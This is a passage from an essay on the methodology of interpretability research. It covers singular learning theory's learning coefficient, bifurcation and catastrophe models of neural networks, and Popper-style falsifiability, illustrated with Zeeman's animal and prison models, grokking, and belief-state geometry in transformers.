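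Near a minimum, the parameter settings whose loss exceeds the minimum loss by less than a small amount ε fill a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ (lambda) is the learning coefficient. A small λ therefore means that many nearby settings do almost as well as the best one.

- For an error of x², the set has a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. With *d* independent parameters of this kind, λ is *d*/2.
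- For the error (u + v)², whose lowest points form a line, the set is a strip of width proportional to √ε. Again λ is 1/2, although there are two parameters.
- For x⁴/4, the cusp potential at a = b = 0, the width is proportional to the fourth root of ε, and λ is 1/4. Each trough at a = 3 has λ = 1/2, so the tip of the cusp is roomier than the troughs on either side.

The free energy of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the total weight in that region before scaling, so a region with a lower free energy has more of the posterior probability. For large *n* it is approximately

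F = nL + λ log n,

where *L* is the lowest loss in the region and the logarithm is the natural one. The second term comes from the volume. With *n* examples, only settings within about 1/n of the lowest loss still carry much weight, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of that is λ log n.

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while region B has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 20.

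| Examples *n* | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Region with more probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 228.2 | A |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 1,084.2 | A |
| 14,360 | 1,483.9 | 1,483.8 | about equal |
| 20,000 | 2,049.5 | 1,998.1 | B |

The two free energies are equal when 0.01n = 15 log n, at about n = 14,360. The transition in the Bayesian posterior is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on the free energy. At 14,000 examples region A is about 25 times as probable as B, and at 15,000 B is about 320 times as probable as A. The transition's position is uncertain because the formula leaves out smaller terms. If those terms differed by 5 between the regions, the transition would move by about 560 examples.

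### Why a theorem about posteriors may not cover training

The posterior behaves like a system under Maxwell's convention, which always occupies the deepest trough. It is calculated over the whole parameter space separately for each value of *n*, so a ridge between A and B cannot keep it in A, and it has no hysteresis. Gradient training is more like the cardboard disk, because it starts from one parameter setting and moves downhill. At 20,000 examples the posterior favours B by more than 10²² to one, but a network that began in A may stay there if the ridge between them is high enough. Another network might reach B with only 1,000 examples if B is downhill from its starting point.

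The horizontal axes also differ. The posterior changes with the number of examples, *n*, while a training graph shows the number of steps. The two can coincide when a language model sees each piece of text only once, but then *n* grows before the network has time to settle into the posterior for any one value of *n*. Guckenheimer's objection about time applies here too.

Some evidence suggests that the gap is small in practice. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) compared how often gradient training arrives at a given function with that function's posterior probability, and found a strong correlation across a range of networks and datasets. Their result concerns where training ends up, so it gives less support to claims about the order of events during training, which interpretability researchers mostly want to make.

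Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) examined that order in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Their toy network is trained to compress several features into two dimensions and then recover them, so each feature can be drawn as an arrow on a page. They proved that the loss has zero slope at certain arrangements in which the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. As the sample grew, the posterior moved from polygons with a higher loss and a lower λ to ones with a lower loss and a higher λ. In separate experiments, gradient training stayed near some of the same polygons for a while, then generally moved toward lower loss and higher λ as well.

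The researchers were careful to distinguish transitions in training from transitions in the posterior. They conjectured that each transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior, and their experiments were consistent with this but did not prove it. The toy network is a favourable case because they had an exact formula for its loss, which nobody has for a language model.

### Evidence from larger networks

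Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) moved on to transformers in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. They trained a small two-layer language model and a second transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its input. They estimated λ repeatedly during training, marked the end of a stage wherever the estimate levelled off, and checked what each network could do at those points. In the language model, the stages matched a sensible sequence. The model first learned which words tend to follow which, then learned longer common phrases, and later formed the attention components that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

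The agreement is informative because the researchers did not use these abilities to calculate λ. But by Stewart's distinction their explanation is an assumed model, because they saw stages and proposed that a change of region explained them. Many measurements change when a network learns something, so λ might change with the learning without helping to cause it. A later version of the paper calls the evidence for a link suggestive, which seems right.

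*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tests a case closer to the worked example. The transformers could solve regression problems with a general method that works on any problem, or with a specialised one that fits the problems in the training data. With a moderate variety of training problems, the networks learned the general method first and later abandoned it for the specialised one. The free energy formula would explain this switch if the general method has a higher loss and a lower λ, like region A. The estimates of λ supported this. This is a better test than matching stages to abilities, because the estimates could have shown that the specialised method had the lower λ.

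Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) took another approach in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. If λ measures how much room a network has around its parameters, a network with a low λ should still perform well after its parameters are rounded or simplified. In the Pythia family of language models, estimates of λ correlated closely with compressibility, in some cases almost linearly. This supports λ as a measure of complexity without relying on any claim about transitions. Ji and colleagues have since applied the theory to language models with billions of parameters.

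### How researchers estimate λ

Nobody can calculate λ directly for a large network, so researchers use a method that Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (2023). A sampling program starts at the trained parameters and wanders around nearby. Each of its steps combines a move downhill, some random noise and a gentle pull back towards the start. The estimate is

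λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss of the samples − loss at the trained parameters).

The formula follows from the definition of λ. If the volume of settings with excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ, and the sampler visits settings in proportion to e^(−nε/log n), then the average excess loss is λ log n / n. Multiplying this average by n / log n gives λ.

With a million examples, the multiplier is about 72,400. A trained loss of 3.2000 and an average nearby loss of 3.2014 then give an estimate of about 101. An error of 0.0001 in the average would change the estimate by about 7. If the trained network is not at a minimum, the sampler may find settings with a lower loss. An average of 3.1995 would give an estimate of −36. A real learning coefficient cannot be negative, so the researcher could at least tell that something had gone wrong.

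Other failures give no such warning. The sampler leaves the region if its steps are too large, and it fails to explore the region if they are too small or too few. If the pull back to the start is too strong, the estimate reflects the pull more than the network. The researchers therefore tested the method on deep linear networks, which are simple enough that mathematicians can calculate the true λ. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) compared several samplers on such networks. They point out that the usual proofs that these samplers work rely on assumptions that are probably false for landscapes with flat valleys. So the estimator has its own problem with assumptions, and good results on linear networks only partly make up for it. A change in λ̂ during training is more convincing when it appears across different step sizes and samplers.

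### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the study that compared training with the posterior, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise, or do well on data they have not seen. One of his objections is that its main results describe the limit of unlimited data. The puzzle is why networks generalise from limited data, even though many functions that fit the training examples would fail on new ones.

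He also argued that the theory leaves open the most important question, which is what functions real architectures give a low λ. The theory implies that the posterior gives more weight to regions with a low λ, but not that those regions contain functions suited to the real world. Watanabe's theorems would hold even for a network in which useless functions had the lowest λ, so an explanation of generalisation must also answer this question.

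One reply is that many researchers now use λ to detect when a network's internal structure changes, which doesn't depend on explaining generalisation. Another is that they can measure λ locally and with finite data, so they don't need the infinite-data limit. The compression results also partly support the missing claim by connecting a low λ to a kind of simplicity. These replies are a good defence of the measurements, but they don't answer Skalse's point about generalisation, because a simple function can still be the wrong one.

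### Two derivations that show their assumptions

Two papers from 2026 show how to deduce a bifurcation (a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states or cycles) from a neural network's equations.

To generate text, a program normally picks one word from a language model's list of probabilities and feeds it back into the model. Some recent methods instead feed back an average of the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent all the words, weighted by their probabilities. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studies the second kind of feedback with a fixed prompt and one average fed back at a time, so each pass through the model turns one vector into the next. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, these vectors have 896 entries. The two controls were the temperature, which makes the probabilities more or less even, and the strength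 of a fixed vector added to the model's activations. At some settings the model repeated a phrase such as "is it" forever, and at others its output was chaotic.

Thom's theorem doesn't apply to this loop because the theorem assumes a potential, which the loop lacks. Jones shows that if one removes the transformer and connects the model's input straight to its output stage, each step lowers an energy, so the loop can't cycle. This holds for models that, like this one, use the same table of word vectors at both ends. With the transformer in place, the loop does cycle. Jones proved by computer that three cycles exist, so no energy can fall at every step. Jones therefore used the theory of bifurcations in repeated maps, which doesn't need a potential.

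That theory has conditions of its own, and the paper lists them in a table beside the evidence for each. Most involve a multiplier, the factor by which a small displacement grows or shrinks after one trip round a cycle. Some of the entries are:

| Claim | Requirement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, where a stable and an unstable cycle meet and vanish | A multiplier of +1 and two nonzero coefficients | All found at the fold of the "is it" cycle | Shown |
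| Flip, where a cycle gives way to one twice as long | A multiplier of −1, a nonzero crossing speed and a nonzero cubic coefficient | Multiplier and doubled cycle found at every level; cubic coefficient found only at two other flips | Partly shown |
| Cusp | A multiplier of +1, a zero quadratic coefficient, a nonzero cubic one, and controls that act independently | All found at six cusps | Shown |
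| Feigenbaum's constant | Gaps between successive flips shrink by a ratio approaching 4.6692 | Ratio reaches 4.6688 | Consistent |

The entry for flips is the most instructive because it offers more than an attractive diagram of doubling cycles, which a less careful author could have treated as enough.

Jones also showed the reduction that Stewart had wanted to see. At the fold of the "is it" cycle, one multiplier is 1 and the next largest is 0.037, so displacements in every other direction shrink quickly and the behavior depends on a single direction. Jones used the model's derivatives to predict how many trips a trajectory would take to pass the place where the cycle had vanished, and fixed these forecasts before running the tests. One version of the forecast was within a single trip in 42 of 48 cases. The six misses all occurred at one fold, where the passages were 3 to 5 percent shorter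 than predicted. This version was the secondary forecast in the first round of tests, and Jones made it the primary one after seeing those results, so the second round, with 18 successes out of 24, is the fairer test.

The study also shows that inferring a system's dynamics from its behaviour can give the wrong answer. Along one line of settings, Jones found 182 at which the loop was chaotic. At 65 of them, the most probable word followed an exactly repeating pattern for 2,000 steps while the underlying probabilities did not repeat, so someone who read only the text would have called the loop periodic. Jones also says that ordinary text generation, in which the context keeps growing, is a different system.

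*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (Kiselev, 2026) derives a cusp of the kind on Thom's list. A mixture-of-experts network contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of input to one or a few of them. Sometimes the router sends nearly everything to the same few experts, leaving the rest mostly unused.

Kiselev's model has two experts, each with a score. Whenever the router picks an expert, that expert's score rises a little, while both scores steadily decay. If *y* is the difference between the scores, then on average

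dy/dt = a tanh(y/2T) − γy + h.

Here *a* is the strength of the reward for being picked, γ is the rate of decay, *T* is the router's temperature, *h* is any outside advantage for one expert, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Because *y* is a single number, a potential exists, and Kiselev writes it out. When *h* is zero and *a* exceeds 2γ*T*, the balanced state becomes unstable and a lopsided state appears on each side of it. This symmetrical split is not generic, so Kiselev includes *h* as a second control and obtains a cusp with its tip at *a* = 2γ*T* and *h* = 0. He also checks that the third derivative is not zero there and that the two controls act independently, as a cusp requires.

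By Kiselev's formula, with a = 4 and γ = T = 1, the router has two stable states as long as *h* lies between about −1.07 and 1.07. If the first expert dominates, the second needs an advantage of more than about 1.07 before the load switches to it, and the first then needs the same advantage to switch it back. He also predicts that a correction of strength ρ against uneven loads reduces *a* to a − ρ, so in this example hysteresis should vanish once ρ reaches 2.

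In Kiselev's simulations, the hysteresis loop widened with *a* and shrank with ρ, as predicted. But the simulations use the same scoring rule from which he derived the formula, so they show that his averaging is accurate, not that real routers follow the rule. His small trained networks, in which the router picks exactly one expert, are closer to real routers. In these, an outside advantage made the load collapse onto one expert, and a balancing penalty reduced the collapse. But the networks also got stuck in states where one expert received nothing, which he says do not reduce to an ordinary fold. He presents the cusp as one possible local mechanism, not as a theorem about mixture-of-experts networks in general. The cusp follows from a scoring rule that he assumed, and readers can tell which part of his argument is derived and which is assumed.

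### The dispute over polysemantic neurons

In the 2026 talk *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, Ashour applied catastrophe theory to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several, often unrelated features. Many researchers attribute polysemanticity to superposition. According to the abstract, the work analyses toy models using statistical mechanics, nonlinear dynamics and catastrophe theory, and compares the analysis with experiments.

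A toy model could meet the requirements of Thom's theorem, because its loss is a potential and one could vary how rarely each feature occurs as a control. The abstract does not specify a potential, a control or a type of catastrophe, so it is unclear whether "catastrophe" in the title has its mathematical meaning. "Inevitable" is also hard to reconcile with the strategies to mitigate polysemanticity promised in the abstract. Presumably polysemanticity is inevitable only under certain conditions, and readers most need to know those conditions.

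The empirical premise is also disputed. The abstract states that researchers observe polysemantic neurons in most deep networks, including the best language models. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

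Part of this disagreement may come from different ways of counting polysemantic neurons. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so he counts a neuron with one function when positive and another when negative as not polysemantic, while Ashour might count it as polysemantic. Anthropic's finding is compatible with a neuron that responds to one concept in a recipe and another in a legal contract, as long as the two concepts rarely occur together. Even so, if Cammarata's estimate holds for other language models, a proof that polysemanticity is inevitable in a toy model would mainly show that the toy model is unlike them.

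## State what the claim rules out

A claim can satisfy every condition of its theorem and still give readers almost no information. Suppose a researcher reports only that a language model's average activations for the seven weekdays lie on a loop. A closed curve can pass through any seven points, so no set of activations could contradict the report. The claim becomes much stronger if the researcher adds that the days follow calendar order around the loop, because that rules out 359 of the 360 possible orders, ignoring starting point and direction.

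The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and argued that a claim has more content the more observations it rules out. A claim with a lot of content can still be false. For example, the claim that the weekdays are arranged alphabetically rules out many arrangements, but it is wrong. Barez and colleagues point to recent work arguing that interpretability claims should be both falsifiable and reproducible.

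### Why Thom's theorem gives almost no numbers

Thom's theorem identifies a catastrophe only up to a smooth change of coordinates, which limits what a modeller can use it to rule out. Suppose two experimenters use different instruments to study the same system, the cusp worked out earlier with the splitting factor at 3. One measures the control as *b* and the state as *x*. The other measures the control as *c*, where *b* = *c* + *c*³, and the state as *y* = *e*ˣ.

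| | First experimenter | Second experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| Setting for the upward jump | b = 2 | c = 1 |
| Upward jump | −1 to 2 | 0.37 to 7.39 |
| Setting for the downward jump | b = −2 | c = −1 |
| Downward jump | 1 to −2 | 2.72 to 0.14 |

The experimenters disagree about where the two jumps occur, how big they are, and whether they are the same size. They agree that there are two jumps and that the upward one comes at a higher setting. The theorem applies equally to both sets of readings, so it can support only the points on which the readings agree.

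Thom designed his method to draw conclusions about a process without knowing the model that underlies it. In *Continuous models*, he describes assuming that some differential model exists and reasoning from that assumption. The conclusions must hold for every such model, so they can't include a number that differs between models.

A smooth change of coordinates does preserve a few exponents. Close to the tip of a cusp, the width of the region with two stable states is proportional to the 3/2 power of the distance from the tip, so at a hundredth of the distance the region is a thousandth as wide. But checking this on a dog would require grading its rage and fear much more finely than anyone can by looking at its mouth and ears.

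The freedom to change coordinates also makes a surface easier to fit. Stewart acknowledged that a modeller can adjust a catastrophe model indefinitely by changing variables, although he thought linear changes were enough for a first fit. In his example, four data points lie at the corners of a square. A circle fits them exactly, and so do two crossing diagonals or a pair of parallel lines. A modeller can choose between these only with more data, so Stewart advised choosing the class of model before fitting it in detail.

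### What the dog model rules out

Zeeman's dog model combines his starting assumptions, statements that follow almost automatically from them, and statements that an experiment could show to be false.

| Statement | What it adds |
|---|---|
| An angry dog attacks and a frightened dog flees. | Nothing; Zeeman started from it. |
| A dog that is both angry and frightened rarely stays neutral. | Nothing; Zeeman started from it. |
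| An attacking dog that grows more frightened suddenly flees. | Very little. If the dog ends up fleeing and skips the behaviours in between, the change has to be sudden. |
| At a fixed level of rage, the dog breaks off its attack at one level of fear and resumes it only at a lower level. | It rules out a dog that switches at the same level in both directions. |
| When both emotions are weak, behaviour changes gradually. | It rules out sudden switches in a calm dog. |
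| No mood allows three stable responses. | It rules out a dog that might attack, flee or freeze in the same mood. |

So the model is falsifiable, but Zeeman's article mostly emphasizes the statements in the first three rows and reports no measurement of the two levels of fear. Zeeman thought nobody should be surprised that frightening an angry dog has a different effect from angering a frightened one. That is probably true, but saying that the effects differ is a much weaker claim than saying that there are two separate thresholds.

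The last row shows how a claim can lose content. If someone had found a dog that also froze, Zeeman could have replaced the cusp with the three-state butterfly from his anorexia model. That would have weakened the claim from "the dog follows a cusp", which rules out a third response, to "the dog follows one of the elementary catastrophes", which allows it.

### Zeeman's five signs

Zeeman listed five signs of a cusp:

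- **Bimodality:** two behaviours are common under the same conditions.
- **Sudden jumps:** the system switches abruptly between them.
- **Hysteresis:** the switch happens at different settings in each direction.
- **Inaccessibility:** the system avoids a middle range of behaviour.
- **Divergence:** a small difference at the start leads to a large difference at the end.

He advised anyone who notices one sign to look for the other four, and to consider the process a candidate for a cusp model if more than one turns up. This test is easy to pass because the signs are not independent. A tossed coin shows three of the five: it lands on one of two faces, almost never rests on its edge, and can land differently after two nearly identical throws. Yet nobody is slowly varying a control, and a cusp model explains nothing about the coin.

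Zeeman drew the surface in the dog model using bimodality and inaccessibility. Together they imply that any change in a dog's behaviour is sudden, so only hysteresis and divergence could test the model. Divergence is the weaker test because many systems without a cusp are also sensitive to small differences.

Zeeman found all five signs in his model of war, where the controls are threat and cost. He saw hysteresis in the delays before a nation declares war or surrenders. But a delay counts as hysteresis only if the nation returns to peace at a lower level of threat than the one that drove it to war. He identified the inaccessible middle range as negotiation and compromise. Taken literally, this rules out negotiating while at war, but the two sides in the Korean War negotiated for two years while they went on fighting. A defender could reply that the costs had changed by then, but this would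 be convincing only if someone had said beforehand how to measure them.

Zeeman's stock market model has a similar difficulty. A cusp allows jumps in both directions, whereas markets crash quickly and recover slowly. Zeeman suggested that a falling market drives out speculators, and that their departure moves the market away from the region where jumps are possible before it recovers. He may be right, but he added this to account for the slow recovery everyone already knew about, so that recovery can't also count as evidence for the model.

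### The territorial fish

Zeeman made a riskier prediction about tropical fish that guard nests on coral reefs. The model's controls are the size of an invading fish and the distance from the nest. A fish that meets a larger rival far from home flees until it reaches the defence perimeter, a certain distance from its nest, where it turns and fights. A fish that starts at its nest chases the intruder as far as the attack perimeter and then gives up. The shape of the cusp implies that the defence perimeter is smaller than the attack perimeter, and that a larger invader can come closer before the fish will fight.

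The prediction that the two perimeters differ does not follow from the familiar fact that such fish are bolder near their nests. If a fish compared its distance from the nest with a fixed limit, the perimeters would coincide. Zeeman also remarks that the model explains why the member of a mating pair nearer the nest defends it more vigorously. That adds little, because people had already observed this behavior and it would follow from any model in which aggression falls with distance.

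In 1980, Patrick Colgan, W. Nowell and N. W. Stokes published a test in which they used a wooden dummy fish to stage attacks on the nests of pumpkinseed sunfish in Lake Opinicon, Ontario. Stewart reports that the sunfish attacked when the dummy came within about 13 centimetres and stopped only when it had retreated to about 18. Zeeman had predicted that the second distance would be larger. Stewart gives no sample size or spread, so it is hard to tell how reliable the 5-centimetre difference is.

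Slow reactions could also explain the result. A fish that takes a moment to notice an intruder and another moment to stop chasing it would start late and stop late, without having two stable states. An experimenter could separate the explanations by moving the dummy more slowly, because a gap caused by slow reactions would shrink, while one caused by hysteresis would remain. Varying the dummy's size would test the cusp itself, since the two perimeters should merge below some size.

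Other influences on the fish complicate such a test. Colgan and Brown, in *Dynamics of nest defense by male centrarchid fish*, watched nesting males of four species in the sunfish family to see whether they responded to an intruder's size, its position in the water, its threat to the brood or the stage of the nest. Largemouth bass attacked intruders farthest from the nest, and rock bass attacked closest to it. If nest stage matters as well as size and distance, a model with two controls applies only to nests at the same stage.

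The 1980 test led to a new idea about how territories fit together. If each fish had a single perimeter, territories would pack together rim to rim, and a fish crossing the lake to feed would have to fight continually. With two perimeters, one fish's attack perimeter could touch its neighbour's defence perimeter. At the measured distances, the nests would be about 31 centimetres apart, with a 5-centimetre lane between them where a passing fish provokes neither owner. Sussmann and Zahler's charge of mere restatement is much fairer against the dog model than against this one.

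Stewart, Tim Poston and the psychologist Peter Peregoy worked on a cusp model of perception, with more mixed results. Peregoy and Stewart showed students drawings that changed by degrees from a man's face into a kneeling woman, and asked them to rate each one on a scale from −5 to 5. A cusp fitted the ratings better than any linear model. The researchers then showed the drawings in sequence to test for hysteresis. On the first pass the students switched late, as a cusp predicts. On the way back the prediction failed, because they switched slightly before the point where the two interpretations were equally good. Stewart attributed this to learning, and Peregoy and Zeeman began adapting another theory to explain it. The model still deserves credit for making a prediction that could fail.

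### Phase transitions in neural networks

When critics told Thom that he was offering only a metaphor, he took it as a compliment. Solving for Pattern quotes an interview in which he replied that a metaphor is already progress where there was nothing before, and that many metaphors express strict relations that can be put into exact mathematics. Until someone states those relations mathematically, though, it is hard to say what would count against the metaphor.

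"Phase transition" is often a metaphor of this kind in interpretability. In physics the term covers changes such as boiling, in which the density of water drops abruptly at a definite temperature for a given pressure. Barez and colleagues use it broadly for qualitative shifts in a network's behaviour or representations, and say they do not assume the shifts are simultaneous or discontinuous. The label is convenient for a survey, but in this sense almost any network that learns something useful goes through a phase transition, so reporting one rules out very little.

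A steep curve shows that a measured quantity changed quickly. A claim about mechanism needs more support, because many small, steady changes can add up to a steep curve. Suppose that 20 components of a network each contribute to a score, that each contribution rises steadily from −0.3 to 0.3 during training, and that the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

| Part of training completed | Each contribution | Total score | Probability of a correct answer |
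|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.30 | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| 20% | −0.18 | −3.6 | 3% |
| 40% | −0.06 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 60% | 0.06 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 80% | 0.18 | 3.6 | 97% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 6.0 | 99.8% |

More than half of the improvement happens in a fifth of the time, although no component speeds up, so someone looking for a part that suddenly switched on would not find one.

Barez and colleagues describe a real case of this from a 2024 study by Singh and colleagues on attention heads, components that let a transformer draw on earlier parts of a text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it, and the ability to do this can appear abruptly during training. In controlled settings, many heads developed the behaviour gradually, and their largely additive contributions produced the sharp overall change. It would therefore have been false to claim that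 a component formed suddenly, even though the network's ability did rise sharply.

Grokking is another mismatch between behaviour and mechanism. A small network learning a task such as modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) first memorises its training examples. Much later, its accuracy on new examples suddenly rises, although the general method has been growing gradually inside the network while accuracy was still flat. One explanation is that a memorising circuit and a general one compete, and training strengthens whichever is more efficient. If so, a network that has learned the general method should go back to memorising if it continues training on few enough examples, because memorising is more efficient when there are fewer examples to memorise. Barez and colleagues report that Varma and colleagues predicted and confirmed this reversal in 2023, which is much better evidence for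 a mechanism than another sudden rise in accuracy would have been.

Some researchers do define phases by measurement. Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, trained about 2,500 networks while varying how noisy the training was and how much data there was relative to the size of the network. They sorted the results into five phases with four kinds of measurement:

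- the training loss;
- how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters;
- whether a path of low loss connects separately trained networks;
- how similar those networks' outputs are.

For example, a network in the overfitted phase has a low training loss, a smooth valley and good connections to other networks, but its outputs resemble theirs less than in the generalising phase. The researchers expect networks to be alike within a phase and to change abruptly at its borders. The scheme could therefore be wrong, because the measurements could have changed smoothly everywhere. But the definitions use terms such as "relatively large", so another team might draw the borders elsewhere unless it used the same cut-offs. Schürholt and colleagues themselves consider it unsettled whether the new abilities that appear in larger language models are sharp transitions or products of how researchers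 measure them.

Predicting a transition before it happens would be a harder test. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has done this with the learning coefficient, and that nearly all evidence for early warning signs comes from analyzing finished training runs. There has been some progress with other methods. They cite a 2024 study in which Snell and colleagues used small models to predict whether an ability would have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

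### A prediction about belief states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) made a much more specific prediction in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on strings of symbols generated by known random sources. They used only the source to calculate the shape the activations should form.

The sources were hidden Markov processes. Such a process is in one of several states. At each step it emits a symbol and either moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states, so the best strategy is to keep a probability for each state, called a belief, and update it after every symbol.

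Consider a process with two states, A and B, that stays in its current state with probability 0.9. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B, and otherwise emits a 0. An observer who starts with a belief of 0.5 in A and sees a 1 should revise it to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.727.

The process may then change state, which brings the belief in A to

0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273 = 0.682.

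If the next symbol is a 0, the same two steps bring the belief down to 0.404. If the 0 had come before the 1, the final belief would have been 0.505. The order matters because an older symbol is weaker evidence about the present state.

Shai and colleagues write both steps as one formula:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here η is the list of beliefs, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting the symbol *x* while moving from each state to each other state. The bold **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new beliefs add up to one.

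With two states, every belief is a point on a line, and with three it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Plotting the beliefs that follow from all possible strings of symbols gives the predicted figure. For Mess3, a process with three states and three symbols, the figure is a fractal because each symbol maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside itself, and further symbols produce copies of those copies.

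The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next symbol from Mess3, without giving it any information about the states. They then used linear regression to look for the fractal in its final-layer activations, which have 64 entries. A linear fit can rotate, stretch and flatten a cloud of points, but it can't bend the cloud, as the coordinate changes in Thom's theorem can. The prediction therefore ruled out many arrangements that a smooth change of coordinates would have allowed. The fitted points closely matched the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical distance of 0.02 from the correct position.

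The regression had 195 adjustable numbers, so the researchers needed to show that it had not created the figure itself. They made three checks:

- **Earlier stages of training:** the fractal emerged gradually, so it did not come from the network's design or its random starting parameters.
- **Held-out data:** when they fitted the regression to 20 percent of the data, the error on the other 80 percent was similar.
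- **Shuffled beliefs:** when they assigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, although its target was still the same fractal.

A network trained to predict the next symbol might store only the probabilities for that symbol. This could explain the Mess3 result, because in Mess3 those probabilities have much the same geometry as the beliefs. The researchers therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between points in the network's representation closely followed distances between beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), but followed distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. So the network kept information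 that is useful only for predicting later symbols.

This second result is less tidy than the first, because the beliefs appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers. Their theory allows for this, since a network can, before it reaches its output, discard distinctions that don't affect the next symbol. But a theory that allows the figure to be in one layer or spread over all of them rules out less than one that specifies where it will be. The prediction of a linear fit could still have failed, since someone has built by hand a transformer that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

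The processes had only three to five states and two or three symbols, whereas a language model may have a vocabulary of more than 50,000 words and word fragments. Shai and colleagues expect that the beliefs needed for natural language would not fit into the available dimensions, so a network would have to compress them, but they do not specify how. Until someone does, researchers could blame almost any poor match in a large model on compression, so the prediction is much weaker there than for Mess3. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses the figure to update its beliefs.

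### Writing the prediction down first

A researcher can avoid many of these problems by filling in a short statement before taking the measurement:

> In [system], measured by [method], we expect [result] because [mechanism]. If [rival explanation] were correct, we would expect [different result]. We will fit only [quantities] to the data. If we find [result], we will give up [claim].

The last blank is the most useful because filling it in requires the researcher to separate the observation from its explanation. The table shows the completed statement for a further test of the fish model and for a claim that grokking involves two stable solutions.

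| Part of the statement | Territorial fish | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| System and method | Move dummies of several sizes slowly towards a nest and away again. | Train a network on modular addition. Raise the number of examples in steps, then lower it, letting accuracy settle each time. |
| Expected result | The fish starts attacking at a shorter distance than it stops, and the gap closes for small dummies. | The network loses the general method at a smaller number of examples than the number at which it gained it. |
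| Rival explanation | Slow reactions, so the gap shrinks as the dummy moves more slowly. | A single steep threshold, so both changes happen at the same number. |
| Quantities to fit | The two distances for each size of dummy. | The two thresholds for each training run. |
| Result that counts against the claim | The gap disappears at low speed or is the same for every size. | The thresholds differ by no more than the usual variation between runs. |
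| Claim to give up | That the fish has two stable states, if the gap disappears; that a cusp describes them, if size makes no difference. | That both solutions are stable over a range of conditions. The steep rise in accuracy would remain. |

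## Check how the quantities were measured

Zeeman and several colleagues modelled the 1972 disturbances at Gartree, an English prison, in *A model for prison disturbances* (1975), a report from the Directorate of Psychological Services in London. A shorter account, *Prison disturbances* (1976), followed in a conference volume.

The model was a cusp with two controls, tension and alienation. Nobody can observe either directly, so the researchers added up things that a prison records. According to Rosser, they measured alienation as punishment plus segregation, and tension as sickness plus "governor's applications" (prisoners' requests to see the governor) plus welfare visits. They then identified two cusp surfaces in a plot of the data.

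Critics called the variables arbitrary and the statistics improper, and Rosser mostly supports them on this point. The general fault is spurious quantification, which means giving numbers to a concept without showing that they measure it.

These numbers could be misleading for several reasons. An outbreak of flu would raise measured tension even if the mood of the prison stayed the same. A stricter governor would raise measured alienation by punishing more offences. Prisoners who had lost all faith in the governor might stop applying to see him, so measured tension would fall as the mood got worse. And if staff punish and segregate prisoners after a disturbance, the disturbance raises measured alienation, although in the model alienation is a cause of disturbances.

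Thom's theorem allows any smooth relabelling of the controls, so a distorted scale for tension does no harm unless it puts weeks in the wrong order. Suppose one week has 40 cases of sickness, 10 applications and 5 welfare visits, and another has 15, 25 and 10. The plain sums are 55 and 50, so the first week looks more tense. If each application counts double, the sums are 65 and 75, and the order reverses. The theorem doesn't specify which weights make the sum rise and fall with tension, so someone has to find that out separately.

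Two cusps are also easier to fit to data than one, because each cusp on a plane adds at least four adjustable numbers: two for the position of its tip, one for its direction and one for its width. A second cusp therefore needs an independent justification, such as a change in how staff ran the prison.

The choice of scale can reverse a statistical result. Stewart shows this with his half-circle of data, where the correlation between *x* and *y* is zero. Squaring both variables changes the correlation to −1, while replacing *x* with √(25 − *x*²) instead changes it to +1. All three calculations are correct, so the correlation means little until readers know which transformation the statistician chose and why.

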